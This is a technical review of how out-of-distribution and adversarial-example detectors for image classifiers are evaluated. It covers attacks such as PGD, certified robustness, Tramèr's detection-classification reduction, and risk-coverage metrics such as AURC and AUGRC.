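If softmax confidence were tested only with FGSM, it would appear to detect attacks moderately well. With PGD, however, the model is more confident on nearly every attacked image than on nearly every clean one. FGSM did work as an attack, changing the predicted label of 93% of the images. But PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, which probably pushes the model towards high confidence in the wrong class.

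The Mahalanobis distance detects PGD almost perfectly (99.95%) but does no better than chance against DeepFool. PGD presumably pushes an image's features far from the training data, while DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. Neither attack was designed to keep the distance small. An attacker who knew about the detector could add the distance to the loss, so the PGD result is little evidence of how well the detector would work against that attacker.

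Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing: strong attacks, larger models and datasets, a strategy for countering attacks, and adaptive attacks. They ask that every new OOD detector go through at least the first level, and they do not regard the last as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. This standard is reasonable for a method that claims to detect only natural OOD images, but too lenient for one that claims to detect attacks, since the Mahalanobis distance would look excellent in a first-level test with PGD.

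### Attacks on the score itself

Kopetzki and colleagues tested both label attacks and uncertainty attacks on four models that output Dirichlet distributions:

- **PostNet** (Posterior Network) judges an image by how common its features are.
- **PriorNet** trains on OOD images as well as ID images, and learns to output a flat distribution for the OOD images.
- **DDNet** is a single network that learns to reproduce the predictions of an ensemble.
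- **EvNet** is the evidential model of Sensoy and colleagues.

The experiments date from 2020 and used PGD with L2 budgets, with differential entropy as the score. The first two columns give the AUPR for telling label-attacked CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. The last three give the AUPR for telling clean CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images that the attacker altered to lower the classifier's uncertainty.

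| Model | Label attack, 0.1 | Label attack, 4.0 | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, 0.5 | SVHN, 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 63.4% | 31.2% | 81.8% | 23.3% | 18.1% |
| PriorNet | 53.3% | 35.4% | 54.4% | 19.5% | 15.4% |
| DDNet | 55.8% | 31.4% | 82.8% | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| EvNet | 48.4% | 42.5% | 80.3% | 34.6% | 21.0% |

Random scores would give 50% in the label-attack columns. They would give about 28% in the SVHN columns if ID was the positive class, as the AUPR floor suggests. At a budget of 0.5, three of the four models were therefore worse than random at recognising the altered house numbers.

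EvNet was the most robust model when the attacker altered the house-number images, but not when the attacker raised the uncertainty of the CIFAR-10 images. In the second attack, at a budget of 0.5, its AUPR was 21.7%, compared with 28.9% for DDNet. Which model looked more robust therefore depended on which of the two datasets the attacker altered.

PostNet's drop in AUPR under attack is less dramatic than it looks. Kopetzki and colleagues also measured whether low uncertainty identifies correct predictions, and PostNet's AUPR for this fell from 98.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.3% at an attack budget of 4.0. The high clean figure indicates that correct predictions were the positive class. A successful label attack leaves very few of them, so even random scores would have an AUPR close to zero.

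The researchers also trained the models on attacked images. Training on label attacks made the predicted classes more robust but did not help any model detect those attacks.

### Certificates, and the trade-off between ID and OOD images

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given radius can alter a decision. Kopetzki and colleagues certified the decision to accept or reject an image with randomised smoothing, which works as follows:

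1. Choose a threshold on the uncertainty score, using validation images.
2. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image.
3. Accept or reject each copy, and take the majority decision.
4. Use the size of the majority to calculate a certified L2 radius.

If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the majority decision, the standard formula for the radius is

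R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, R is 0.23. The guarantee covers the majority decision, so it applies only to a system that uses the noisy copies in practice.

The table shows the share of images with a certificate for the correct decision at σ = 0.1. ID images come from CIFAR-10 and OOD images from SVHN.

| Model | ID, ordinary training | OOD, ordinary training | ID, trained with noise | OOD, trained with noise |
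|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 97.5% |
| PostNet | 23.6% | 99.3% | 63.3% | 93.4% |
| DDNet | 63.7% | 27.9% | 68.6% | 86.3% |
| EvNet | 53.2% | 54.9% | 58.9% | 92.9% |

A detector that accepted every image would score 100% on the ID images and 0% on the OOD images, so the two scores need to add up to well over 100% to show that a detector can tell them apart. With ordinary training, the sums ranged from 87% to 123%. Training on noisy images raised them to between 152% and 157% for every model except PriorNet, which reached only 99%.

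Training on attacked images often just switched a model from being robust on one kind of image, ID or OOD, to being robust on the other. After training on uncertainty attacks, DDNet had correct certificates at σ = 0.2 for all OOD images but only 4.4% of ID images. Kopetzki and colleagues concluded that each model was robust on one kind or the other, and that achieving both was hard. The threshold may cause part of this trade-off. If noise raises the scores of all images, a threshold chosen on clean images will reject nearly everything.

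A certificate can also apply to a wrong decision. PostNet with ordinary training had certificates for the wrong decision on 74.9% of images, apparently CIFAR-10 images that it rejected. No change to those images within the certified radius would make PostNet accept them.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) certified softmax confidence in *Provable Worst Case Guarantees for the Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* by calculating an upper limit on the confidence that any change within an L∞ budget could produce on an OOD image. Their method, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. If a unit computes 0.5a − 2b and both inputs can change by up to 0.1, its output can change by at most 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. Repeating this for each layer gives a limit on the final confidence, although the ranges usually grow wider than necessary.

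Two later methods, the median smoothing that Kopetzki and colleagues added in 2021 and C-EDL, reduced the share of attacked images that Dirichlet models accept. Networks trained to resist attacks have made the larger gains on OOD detection.

### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an attack is closely linked to classifying the attacked image correctly, even though detection sounds much easier. A detector that is robust at a budget of ε can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust at ε/2, though the classifier is far too slow to use.

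In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on an image x if it accepts x with the correct label, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within a distance ε of x. Now suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The new classifier does the following:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts it, output the detector's label.
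2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Output the label of that image. If there is none, guess.

The search must succeed, because the detector accepts x, and x lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different image, x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x and the detector's label for it must be correct. The same argument applies if the detector accepts x̂ in step 1. The new classifier therefore correctly classifies every image on which the detector was robust.

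The result resembles one for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier would give any other image within ε/2 a different label.

### Using the reduction as a sanity check

The slow classifier is useful because robust classification has well-established records to compare it with. A reader can check a detection claim in three steps:

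1. At one threshold, add up the classifier's error rate on clean images, the share of clean images that the detector rejects, and the share of attacked images that it misses.
2. Subtract the total from 100%. This is a cautious estimate of the claimed robust accuracy, since some images may count twice.
3. Compare it with the accuracy of the best robust classifier at half the budget, for the same dataset and norm.

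For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested a CIFAR-10 detector with an L2 budget of 4.0. The classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images, and the detector rejected up to 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacked ones. The claimed robust accuracy is therefore at least 56%, which implies that a classifier could reach 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget.

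The same detector's MNIST test used a perturbation budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace a 4 with a real image of a 9, which no detector could distinguish from an unaltered input.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and reports that the results of 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art at the time. For example, the CIFAR-10 results of the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied an accuracy of at least 81% at an L∞ budget of 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. Some of the 12 gaps were small, however. One ImageNet detector implied an accuracy of 7% when the best classifier reached 5%, which is weak grounds for suspicion.

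Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, so the likeliest explanation is that their attacks were too weak. Later researchers did break several of the detectors. But the check cannot prove that a claim is false, and it has several limits:

- A slow classifier might really be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr considers this unlikely with current techniques, because more training data seems to help robustness more than extra computation.
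- The check needs error rates at a stated threshold. AUROC alone is not enough.
- The size of a change must behave like a distance, so that two changes of ε/2 add up to at most ε. This rules out attacks that cover part of an image with a patch and measure its size by the number of neighbouring pixels changed.
- The proof concerns attacks on ID images. An OOD image has no correct label, so the check says nothing about attacks that get OOD images accepted.

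Certified detectors are about as accurate as certified classifiers are at half the perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had an accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

### The best recent results on OOD detection under attack

Reported robustness varies widely across three recent methods, largely because they were tested with different attacks. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and an L∞ budget of 8/255. The ROSS and SaGD results are averages over six OOD sets, while the AROS result is for CIFAR-100 alone.

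| Method | Year | What the attack targeted | Clean | Lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AROS | 2024 | The OOD score, on both sets | 88.2% | 76.4% |
| SaGD | 2025 | Probably the label, on both sets | 95.8% | 93.0% |
| ROSS | 2026 | The score that ROSS builds on, one set at a time | 86.6% | 58.8% |

The highest result, from SaGD in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025), is also the least convincing. SaGD trains a network on attacked images and scores each test image by its distance to similar training images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, its AUROC was 87.26% on clean images and higher under four of the five attacks, reaching 88.15%. A competent attack on the score cannot raise AUROC, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. With CIFAR-10, FGSM was the most damaging of the five attacks, although PGD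 has the same perturbation budget and takes more steps. Both results suggest that the attacks did not target the distance score.

The AUROC measured for ATD, an earlier method, depends heavily on the test. Li and colleagues measured 79.6% under PGD. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, attacked the OOD score directly with 1,000 steps of PGD and measured 37.1% on CIFAR-100 and between 59.8% and 68.1% on Places, LSUN and iSUN, which Li and colleagues also used. Mirzaei and Mathis note that ATD's original tests combined several OOD sets, including MNIST, which is much easier to tell from CIFAR-10.

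Mirzaei and Mathis's method, AROS, has the strongest evidence of the three. It passes an image's features through a layer that moves them according to a differential equation, and training encourages the features to settle at stable resting points. In the simplest case, dz/dt = −2(z − z*), the distance from the resting point z* shrinks to 14% of its original value after one unit of time, so the effect of a small perturbation mostly disappears. When Mirzaei and Mathis removed the stability terms from the training loss, the AUROC under PGD fell from 80.1% to 17.6%. The full method's lowest figure was 76.4%, under an adaptive version of AutoAttack.

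The stability theorem covers small displacements of the features, so it gives no certified radius in pixels. A layer that cancels small changes may also leave a gradient-based attack with little gradient to follow, which could make AROS look more robust than it is. This is less likely because AROS kept an AUROC of 78.9% against the full AutoAttack set, which includes a random search that needs no gradients. A longer gradient-free search would test this further.

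Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, present ROSS, which needs no retraining. It scores 25 noisy copies of an image with an existing confidence score, which is higher for images that look in-distribution. It then combines the median S with the median absolute deviation m, a measure of how much the scores vary:

min(T, S) + max(0, S − T) · (1 + λ/m).

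T is the value that 95% of in-distribution validation images exceed, and λ is a constant. Images with a median score above T get a bonus for stable scores.

At 8/255, the best version of ROSS reached 59.1% when the attack made ID images look OOD and 58.8% when it made OOD images look ID. Without ROSS, the same underlying score reached 35.5% and 17.9%. This is a real improvement, but the results are still not far above chance, and with CIFAR-100 as the ID set no version reached 50%. At threshold T, the bonus in ROSS also doesn't change any of the decisions made by median smoothing alone, because an image's final score is above T exactly when its median is.

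The main attacks targeted the score underlying ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly, averaging the gradient over random noise. At 4/255, this lowered AUROC by about three points less than attacking the underlying score, which they attribute to noisier gradients. But an adaptive attacker could always use the simpler attack, so the weaker result shows that this adaptive attack was poor, and a better one might lower the reported AUROC.

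### Checks a reviewer can run

**Plotting detection AUROC against the attack budget can expose a failing attack.** If the attack targets the score and alters both ID and OOD images, the AUROC should fall as the budget grows. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey square. No score can then separate the two sets, so an AUROC above 50% at that budget proves that the attack is failing. A curve that levels off well above 50% or rises again is also suspect. For attacks that target only the label, a rising curve may be genuine, because larger changes can be easier to detect.

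**Attack the score and the label together.** For an ID image, the attack can maximise

log p_k(x′) − λ · u(x′),

where k is a wrong class and u is the uncertainty score. The evaluator should try several wrong classes and several values of λ, since a high value may leave the label unchanged and a low one may leave the uncertainty high. For an OOD image, lowering u is enough.

The attack has to go through every part of the system. If the system adds random noise, the attacker should average the gradient over many draws. If a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. More steps and restarts should not make the attack weaker. If a gradient-free attack is more effective than PGD, the gradients are misleading and the PGD result overstates robustness.

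**Running several attacks and keeping the worst result for each image makes a good result more believable**, because the strongest attack can change from one dataset to another. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares ordinary PGD with a version adapted to the defence's random sampling. On MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products and surfaces, the adapted attack lowered the AUROC to 67.1% and ordinary PGD to 76.2%. On VisA, a similar collection, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, lowering the AUROC to 61.8%, compared with 62.5% for the adapted attack.

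An evaluator who runs several attacks should take the worst result for each image rather than the worst average, because different attacks may succeed on different images. Suppose two attacks each get 30 of 100 OOD images accepted, and 10 of those images are the same. Each attack alone gives an OOD coverage of 30%, but an attacker who can try both reaches 50%. To calculate a worst-case AUROC, the evaluator should use the lowest uncertainty that any attack found for each OOD image and the highest for each ID image. The unaltered image should count as one of the attempts.

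**It helps to compare the attack with a certified bound where one exists.** An attack gives an upper limit on robustness, since a better one might do more damage, and a certificate gives a lower limit. If a method can certify the lowest uncertainty each OOD image can have within the attack budget, the evaluator can compute the AUROC from those values and the clean ID scores. No attack on the OOD images within that budget can push the AUROC any lower. If the certified AUROC is 35% and the best attack leaves 60%, the true worst case lies between them.

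The certificate must use the same norm and budget as the claim. With median smoothing, for example, an L2 change of size ε can move the median score no further than the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the original noisy scores. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles, which may be close enough together to be useful. But an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of about 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, which is more than 17 times σ. The bounds then cover practically the whole range of possible scores. If ROSS's pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise level it uses therefore gives no meaningful guarantee at that budget.

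## Checking that the score also catches wrong predictions

Most people who use an uncertainty score want to avoid wrong predictions, and testing whether the score separates two datasets measures this only indirectly. A score could separate SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 images perfectly and still give a cat that the classifier labels "dog" the same low uncertainty as a cat it labels "cat". An OOD set may also contain shifted images that the classifier still labels correctly, such as blurred dogs, and a score that gives these low uncertainty does worse on the separation test.

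Distance-based scores often do well on OOD pairs but can be poor at catching mistakes. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares several scores on 10,000 test images, 708 of which the classifier mislabelled. The classifier mislabelled 8 of the 5,000 images with the lowest entropy and 48 of the 5,000 with the lowest feature distance. When thresholds were set on separate images to keep the error rate below 5%, the entropy threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images and the distance threshold only 62.0%.

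### The argument for testing mistakes directly

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, presented at ICLR in 2023, made this objection in detail. They use "failure detection" for the task of giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than right ones, whatever caused the mistake. Papers on OOD detection usually give this as their purpose, they argue, but then test whether a score can tell which dataset an image came from. They set three requirements for a better test:

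1. It should use one metric that works for any score and takes into account how the method affects the classifier's accuracy.
2. It should cover many causes of failure, including familiar classes that look different.
3. It should judge the score by whether the classifier's own predictions are right or wrong.

The first requirement matters because some methods change the classifier's training, and therefore which mistakes it makes. A method that makes the classifier less accurate may add mistakes that are easy to detect, which raises the method's AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones.

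### The risk-coverage curve

Selective risk is the error rate among the predictions the model accepts. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The area under this curve is called AURC, and lower values are better.

The five ID images from the earlier examples scored 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and the classifier mislabelled only the one that scored 0.20.

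| Accepts scores up to | Coverage | Accepted mistakes | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 1 | 33.3% |
| 0.30 | 80% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 1 | 20.0% |

AURC is the mean of the last column, or 15.7%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this estimates the error rate a user should expect if they pick the coverage at random. AURC would be 4.0% if the mislabelled image had the highest uncertainty of the five, and 45.7% if it had the lowest.

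AURC depends on accuracy as well as on the order of the scores, since a classifier with fewer mistakes has a lower curve. Jaeger and colleagues chose it as their main metric for this reason. One of the methods they tested, ConfidNet, trains an extra part of the network to estimate the probability of the true class. ConfidNet was better than Monte Carlo dropout at telling right from wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and it had a lower AURC on CIFAR-100, at 6.70% against 7.27% for ConfidNet.

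### How the softmax baseline fared

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several research fields on six ID sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, wildlife photographs, microscope images of tissue, and a version of ImageNet with broad classes. They tested each score on ordinary test images and on some of these shifts:

- **Corruptions:** 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths.
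- **New sub-classes:** unfamiliar members of a familiar class, such as a breed of dog that was not in the training data.
- **New classes:** either classes held out of training or images from another dataset.

None of the published methods beat softmax confidence across all the test sets. Softmax confidence, either from a single pass or averaged over dropout passes, was best or close to best on every ordinary test set and every shift except new classes. On the wildlife photographs, its AURC was 6.2%, compared with 14.3% for ConfidNet.

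The table compares softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance, using a Vision Transformer with CIFAR-100 as the ID set.

| Test images | AURC, softmax confidence | AURC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.42% | 2.14% |
| New sub-classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
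| New classes from SVHN | 45.6% | 47.0% |

An evaluator who used only CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as OOD sets would choose the Mahalanobis distance, although it is worse at catching the classifier's mistakes on familiar classes.

The experiments also suggest that some earlier papers underrated softmax confidence because of rounding. With standard 32-bit numbers, rounding affected the confidence of 82% of the transformer's CIFAR-10 predictions. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting mistakes from 85.9% to 94.9%.

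The comparison is now several years old and includes only a few of the scores in OpenOOD. A newer study, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), supports part of its conclusion. It tested softmax confidence and 18 other scores on sets that mix ID and OOD images. On ImageNet with near-OOD images, softmax confidence had the lowest AURC. On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, several scores beat it. One of them, ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, had an AURC of 33.6%, compared with 36.8% for softmax confidence.

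### The criticism of AURC, and AUGRC

Two years after recommending AURC, Jaeger and two of the same co-authors co-wrote a paper that criticises it. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident mistakes. These mistakes count at almost every threshold, and at the strictest thresholds so few images are accepted that a single mistake greatly raises the error rate.

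*UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the exact weight. If n predictions run from most to least confident, a mistake in position j adds

(1/n) · (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n)

to AURC. Among 10,000 predictions, a mistake in first place counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle.

Suppose a classifier mislabels two of five images, and we rank the images from most to least confident prediction. AURC is 49.7% if the mistakes rank first and last, but 34.7% if they rank second and fourth. In both cases, accuracy is 60% and the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones is 50%.

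Traub and colleagues instead propose generalised risk, which is the number of accepted mistakes divided by the total number of images, including rejected ones. The area under the generalised risk curve is called AUGRC. In the first example, with one mistake in third place, the generalised risks are 0%, 0%, 20%, 20% and 20%, so their mean is 12%. In the two-mistake example, the mean is 24% for both orders.

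AUGRC can also be calculated from accuracy a and the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones, A:

AUGRC = (1 − A) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The formula joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives 10% instead of 12% in the first example, but the difference is negligible with thousands of images. Its second term is the lowest AUGRC possible at that accuracy, and the first is how much imperfect ranking adds to it. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, AUGRC is 0.125% with perfect ranking, 0.6% with an AUROC of 90%, and 2.5% with random scores. AUGRC never exceeds 50%, and it always falls when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same.

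The choice of metric changes published rankings. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy than dropout entropy and ranked its mistakes better, but it had a worse AURC because of a handful of its 446 mistakes. Those images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure label errors.

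Some users should still care most about confident mistakes. A clinic that lets a classifier decide only the clearest 10% of cases needs the selective risk at 10% coverage, and AUGRC gives little information about it. Neither area accounts for some mistakes being worse than others. *UtilityBench* proves this for every metric that depends only on the order of right and wrong answers. Two skin classifiers could therefore have the same AUGRC even if one confuses harmless moles with each other and the other misses melanomas.

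### Different uncertainty measures for different tasks

The best measure of uncertainty can depend on what the measure is used for, even when the trained model is the same. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive a family of measures, each from a different loss function. Total uncertainty is the expected loss when the model predicts with its averaged probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of that expected loss that knowing the true probabilities would remove. The log loss gives entropy as total uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, gives one minus the highest averaged probability as total uncertainty. Its epistemic part is zero whenever all ensemble members predict the same class.

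Suppose one member of an ensemble assigns 51% to "cat" and 49% to "dog", while another assigns 99% and 1%. Both predict "cat", so the zero-one epistemic uncertainty is zero, but the mutual information is 0.19 because their probabilities are far apart.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier prove that the best strategy for selective prediction is to rank images by their expected loss. If the aim is to avoid mistakes, the right measure is therefore total uncertainty with the zero-one loss, which is one minus the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction. This may help explain why softmax confidence did so well in the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues. However, the proof assumes the model's probabilities are accurate, and the main experiment used forest cover data, not images.

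The OOD detection experiment compared three epistemic measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs for a deep ensemble. The Brier loss is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

| OOD set | Log loss (mutual information) | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
| Places365 | 85.6% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| SVHN | 87.2% | 86.8% | 77.6% |

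Mutual information was also best with Monte Carlo dropout and a Laplace approximation, the two other ways of representing uncertainty that were tested. For active learning, which uses uncertainty to choose images for people to label, the zero-one epistemic measure needed the fewest labels. It selects images for which plausible models predict different classes, and a label can show which class is correct.

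The table includes only epistemic measures, so it does not show that mutual information is better than plain entropy or softmax confidence for OOD detection. In experiments by Jaeger and colleagues with CIFAR-10 and Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information had a slightly higher (worse) AURC than entropy on all three sets of new classes. On SVHN, the AURC was 45.3% for mutual information and 43.4% for entropy.

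Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier also warn that the AUROC on an OOD pair depends on both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the kind of shift. New classes, new styles and artificial damage differ from the ID images in different ways, so a measure that does best on one benchmark may just be sensitive to that benchmark's kind of shift.

### The reply in favour of OOD pairs

When an image belongs to an unknown class, every prediction is wrong, so the only correct response is to reject the image. The OOD images in a pair therefore already test failure detection. Li, Sha and colleagues count each accepted OOD image as a mistake in their version of selective risk.

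The objection does apply to the ID side, where a standard OOD test rewards low uncertainty even on images that the classifier gets wrong. The damage depends on accuracy. Suppose a score detects failures perfectly, so that all correct ID predictions have lower uncertainty than both the ID mistakes and the OOD images, and the last two groups are mixed at random. With 95% accuracy on the ID set, the AUROC for the OOD pair is

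0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 50% = 97.5%.

The ImageNet network in OpenOOD is 76.18% accurate. If a score ranks all its correct predictions above its mistakes and unknown objects, but doesn't distinguish between those two groups, its AUROC for detecting unknown objects is 88.1%. A score could beat that only by giving higher confidence to some of the classifier's mistakes than to unknown objects.

Jaeger and colleagues suggest removing the misclassified ID images when testing on new classes. The comparison then covers only one cause of failure, and the evaluator can test the ID mistakes separately. This does not help with shifted images of familiar classes. For those, the evaluator has to check whether each prediction is right.

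### Scoring all kinds of image together

Some researchers test clean, shifted, unknown and attacked images under a single threshold, as in real use. In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Spratling (2023) sets the threshold on softmax confidence so that the model accepts 95% of the clean images it classifies correctly. He counts a decision as correct if the model accepts a right prediction or rejects a wrong one, and calls the share of correct decisions the detection accuracy rate.

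The table gives this rate for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. PixMix mixes training images with pictures such as fractals. The attacks come from AutoAttack, and the meaningless images include scrambled pixels, random blobs and noise.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | New classes | Meaningless | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 74.6% | 62.6% | 63.0% |
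| Adversarial | 85.5% | 80.3% | 68.6% | 49.8% | 13.3% | 59.5% |
| PixMix | 92.9% | 85.4% | 5.6% | 88.0% | 99.7% | 74.3% |

Adversarial training greatly improved results on attacked images, but the network accepted about half the images of new classes and most of the meaningless ones. An evaluation of adversarial defence that used only clean and attacked images would not have revealed these failures. Results also depend heavily on the threshold. When Spratling raised the acceptance rate for correctly classified clean images from 95% to 99%, the ordinary network's result on new classes fell from 74.6% to 39.0%.

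Li, Sha and colleagues use two scores. The system accepts a prediction only if an OOD score indicates that the image is familiar and softmax confidence indicates that the prediction is reliable. For each level of ID coverage, they find the pair of thresholds with the lowest selective risk, and they call the area under the resulting curve DS-AURC ("double scoring"). On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD sets, adding the best OOD score reduced the area from 36.8% to 31.3%. With near-OOD sets, it fell only from 20.2% to 19.6%.

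These gains are optimistic because the metric uses thresholds chosen on the test images and can never get worse when a second score is added. A fairer test used thresholds chosen with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and applied them to MNIST. It measured F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of ID images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. F1 was 26.0% with both scores and 24.9% with the better single score.

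### Selective classification under attack

In a July 2026 study, Sournac and colleagues tested whether training that makes a classifier more accurate under attack also makes its uncertainty better at catching the remaining mistakes. They compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two network sizes, four kinds of image augmentation and three training runs each. They kept the other settings the same and evaluated uncertainty on clean, attacked and corrupted images, using AUGRC as the main metric.

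Higher accuracy under attack did not reliably come with better uncertainty estimates. The table shows results on attacked CIFAR-10 images with the larger network and basic augmentation. IKL-AT trains the network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images, and EV-AT is the researchers' own evidential method. The last two columns come from applying the AUGRC formula to the published averages.

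| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC | Lowest possible AUGRC | AUROC for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 11.7% | 97.5% |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3% | 9.6% | 93.2% |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 97.0% |

IKL-AT has the highest accuracy, but its uncertainty score is the worst at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. EV-AT mostly avoids this problem. Averaged over all four augmentations and over clean and attacked images, its accuracy was 71.84% and its AUGRC (lower is better) was 6.52%, compared with 70.29% and 7.68% for the strongest earlier method.

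Under attack, uncertainty still partly separates right from wrong predictions, although Sournac and colleagues conclude that it no longer does. From their figures, the formula gives AUROCs of about 91% to 93% for the three earlier methods they examine most closely, so most mistakes still get higher uncertainty than most correct predictions. But about half the predictions are wrong, so to keep the error rate among accepted predictions at 5%, these classifiers could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images. With a perfect uncertainty score, IKL-AT could have accepted about 58%.

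The AUROCs under attack probably also overstate how well the score detects mistakes. Standard adversarial training has a lower AUROC on clean images, about 87%, than under attack. AutoAttack does not search for confident mistakes, so many of the mistakes it causes may be unusually easy to detect.

### How the mix of images decides the result

Any combined result depends on how many images of each kind the evaluator includes. For new classes from SVHN, the CIFAR-10 network tested by Jaeger and colleagues had an AURC of 42.9% with softmax confidence. When they reversed the pair, the SVHN network had an AURC of 5.5%. It looks almost eight times as good, but the main reason is that SVHN's test set is 2.6 times the size of CIFAR-10's. If a share e of all predictions is wrong, even a perfect score has an AURC of

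e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

With the full test sets and without the ID mistakes, this is 38.2% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second, so both networks were fairly close to the best possible result.

The same problem affects the MNIST test by Li, Sha and colleagues. Softmax confidence reached an F1 of only 27.2%, even with the best threshold for the test images. With 10,000 MNIST images, accepting every image would have given about 51.5%, so their MNIST set must have had at least 37,000 images and was probably the full collection of 70,000. The low F1 is therefore due more to the number of digits than to how hard they were to detect.

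Averaging the kinds of image separately, as Spratling does, stops large datasets from dominating the score, but the weight of each kind still has to be chosen. Spratling weights his five kinds equally, and PixMix scores best by a wide margin. Adversarial training would beat it if attacked images had more than about 35% of the weight and the other kinds shared the rest equally. Sournac and colleagues weight clean and attacked images equally, which puts IKL-AT slightly ahead of standard adversarial training with basic augmentation (an AUGRC of 7.38% against 7.56%). The order would reverse if attacked images had less than about 40% of the weight.

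It is better to fix one threshold, report each kind of image separately and let readers apply their own weights. Generalised risk makes this easy, because the risk for a mixture is just the weighted average of the risks for each kind. Take the plain evidential model that Barker and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It accepted and misclassified about 2.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, and it accepted 10.9% of the SVHN images and 20.0% of the attacked ones. If 98% of incoming images were ordinary, 1.5% were from SVHN and 0.5% were attacked, the model would accept a wrong prediction on

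0.98 × 2.8% + 0.015 × 10.9% + 0.005 × 20.0% = 3.0%

of all images. About nine in ten of those mistakes would be on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which neither an OOD pair nor an adversarial pair tests. Without any attacks, SVHN images would cause most of the accepted mistakes only if they made up more than about a fifth of what the model received.
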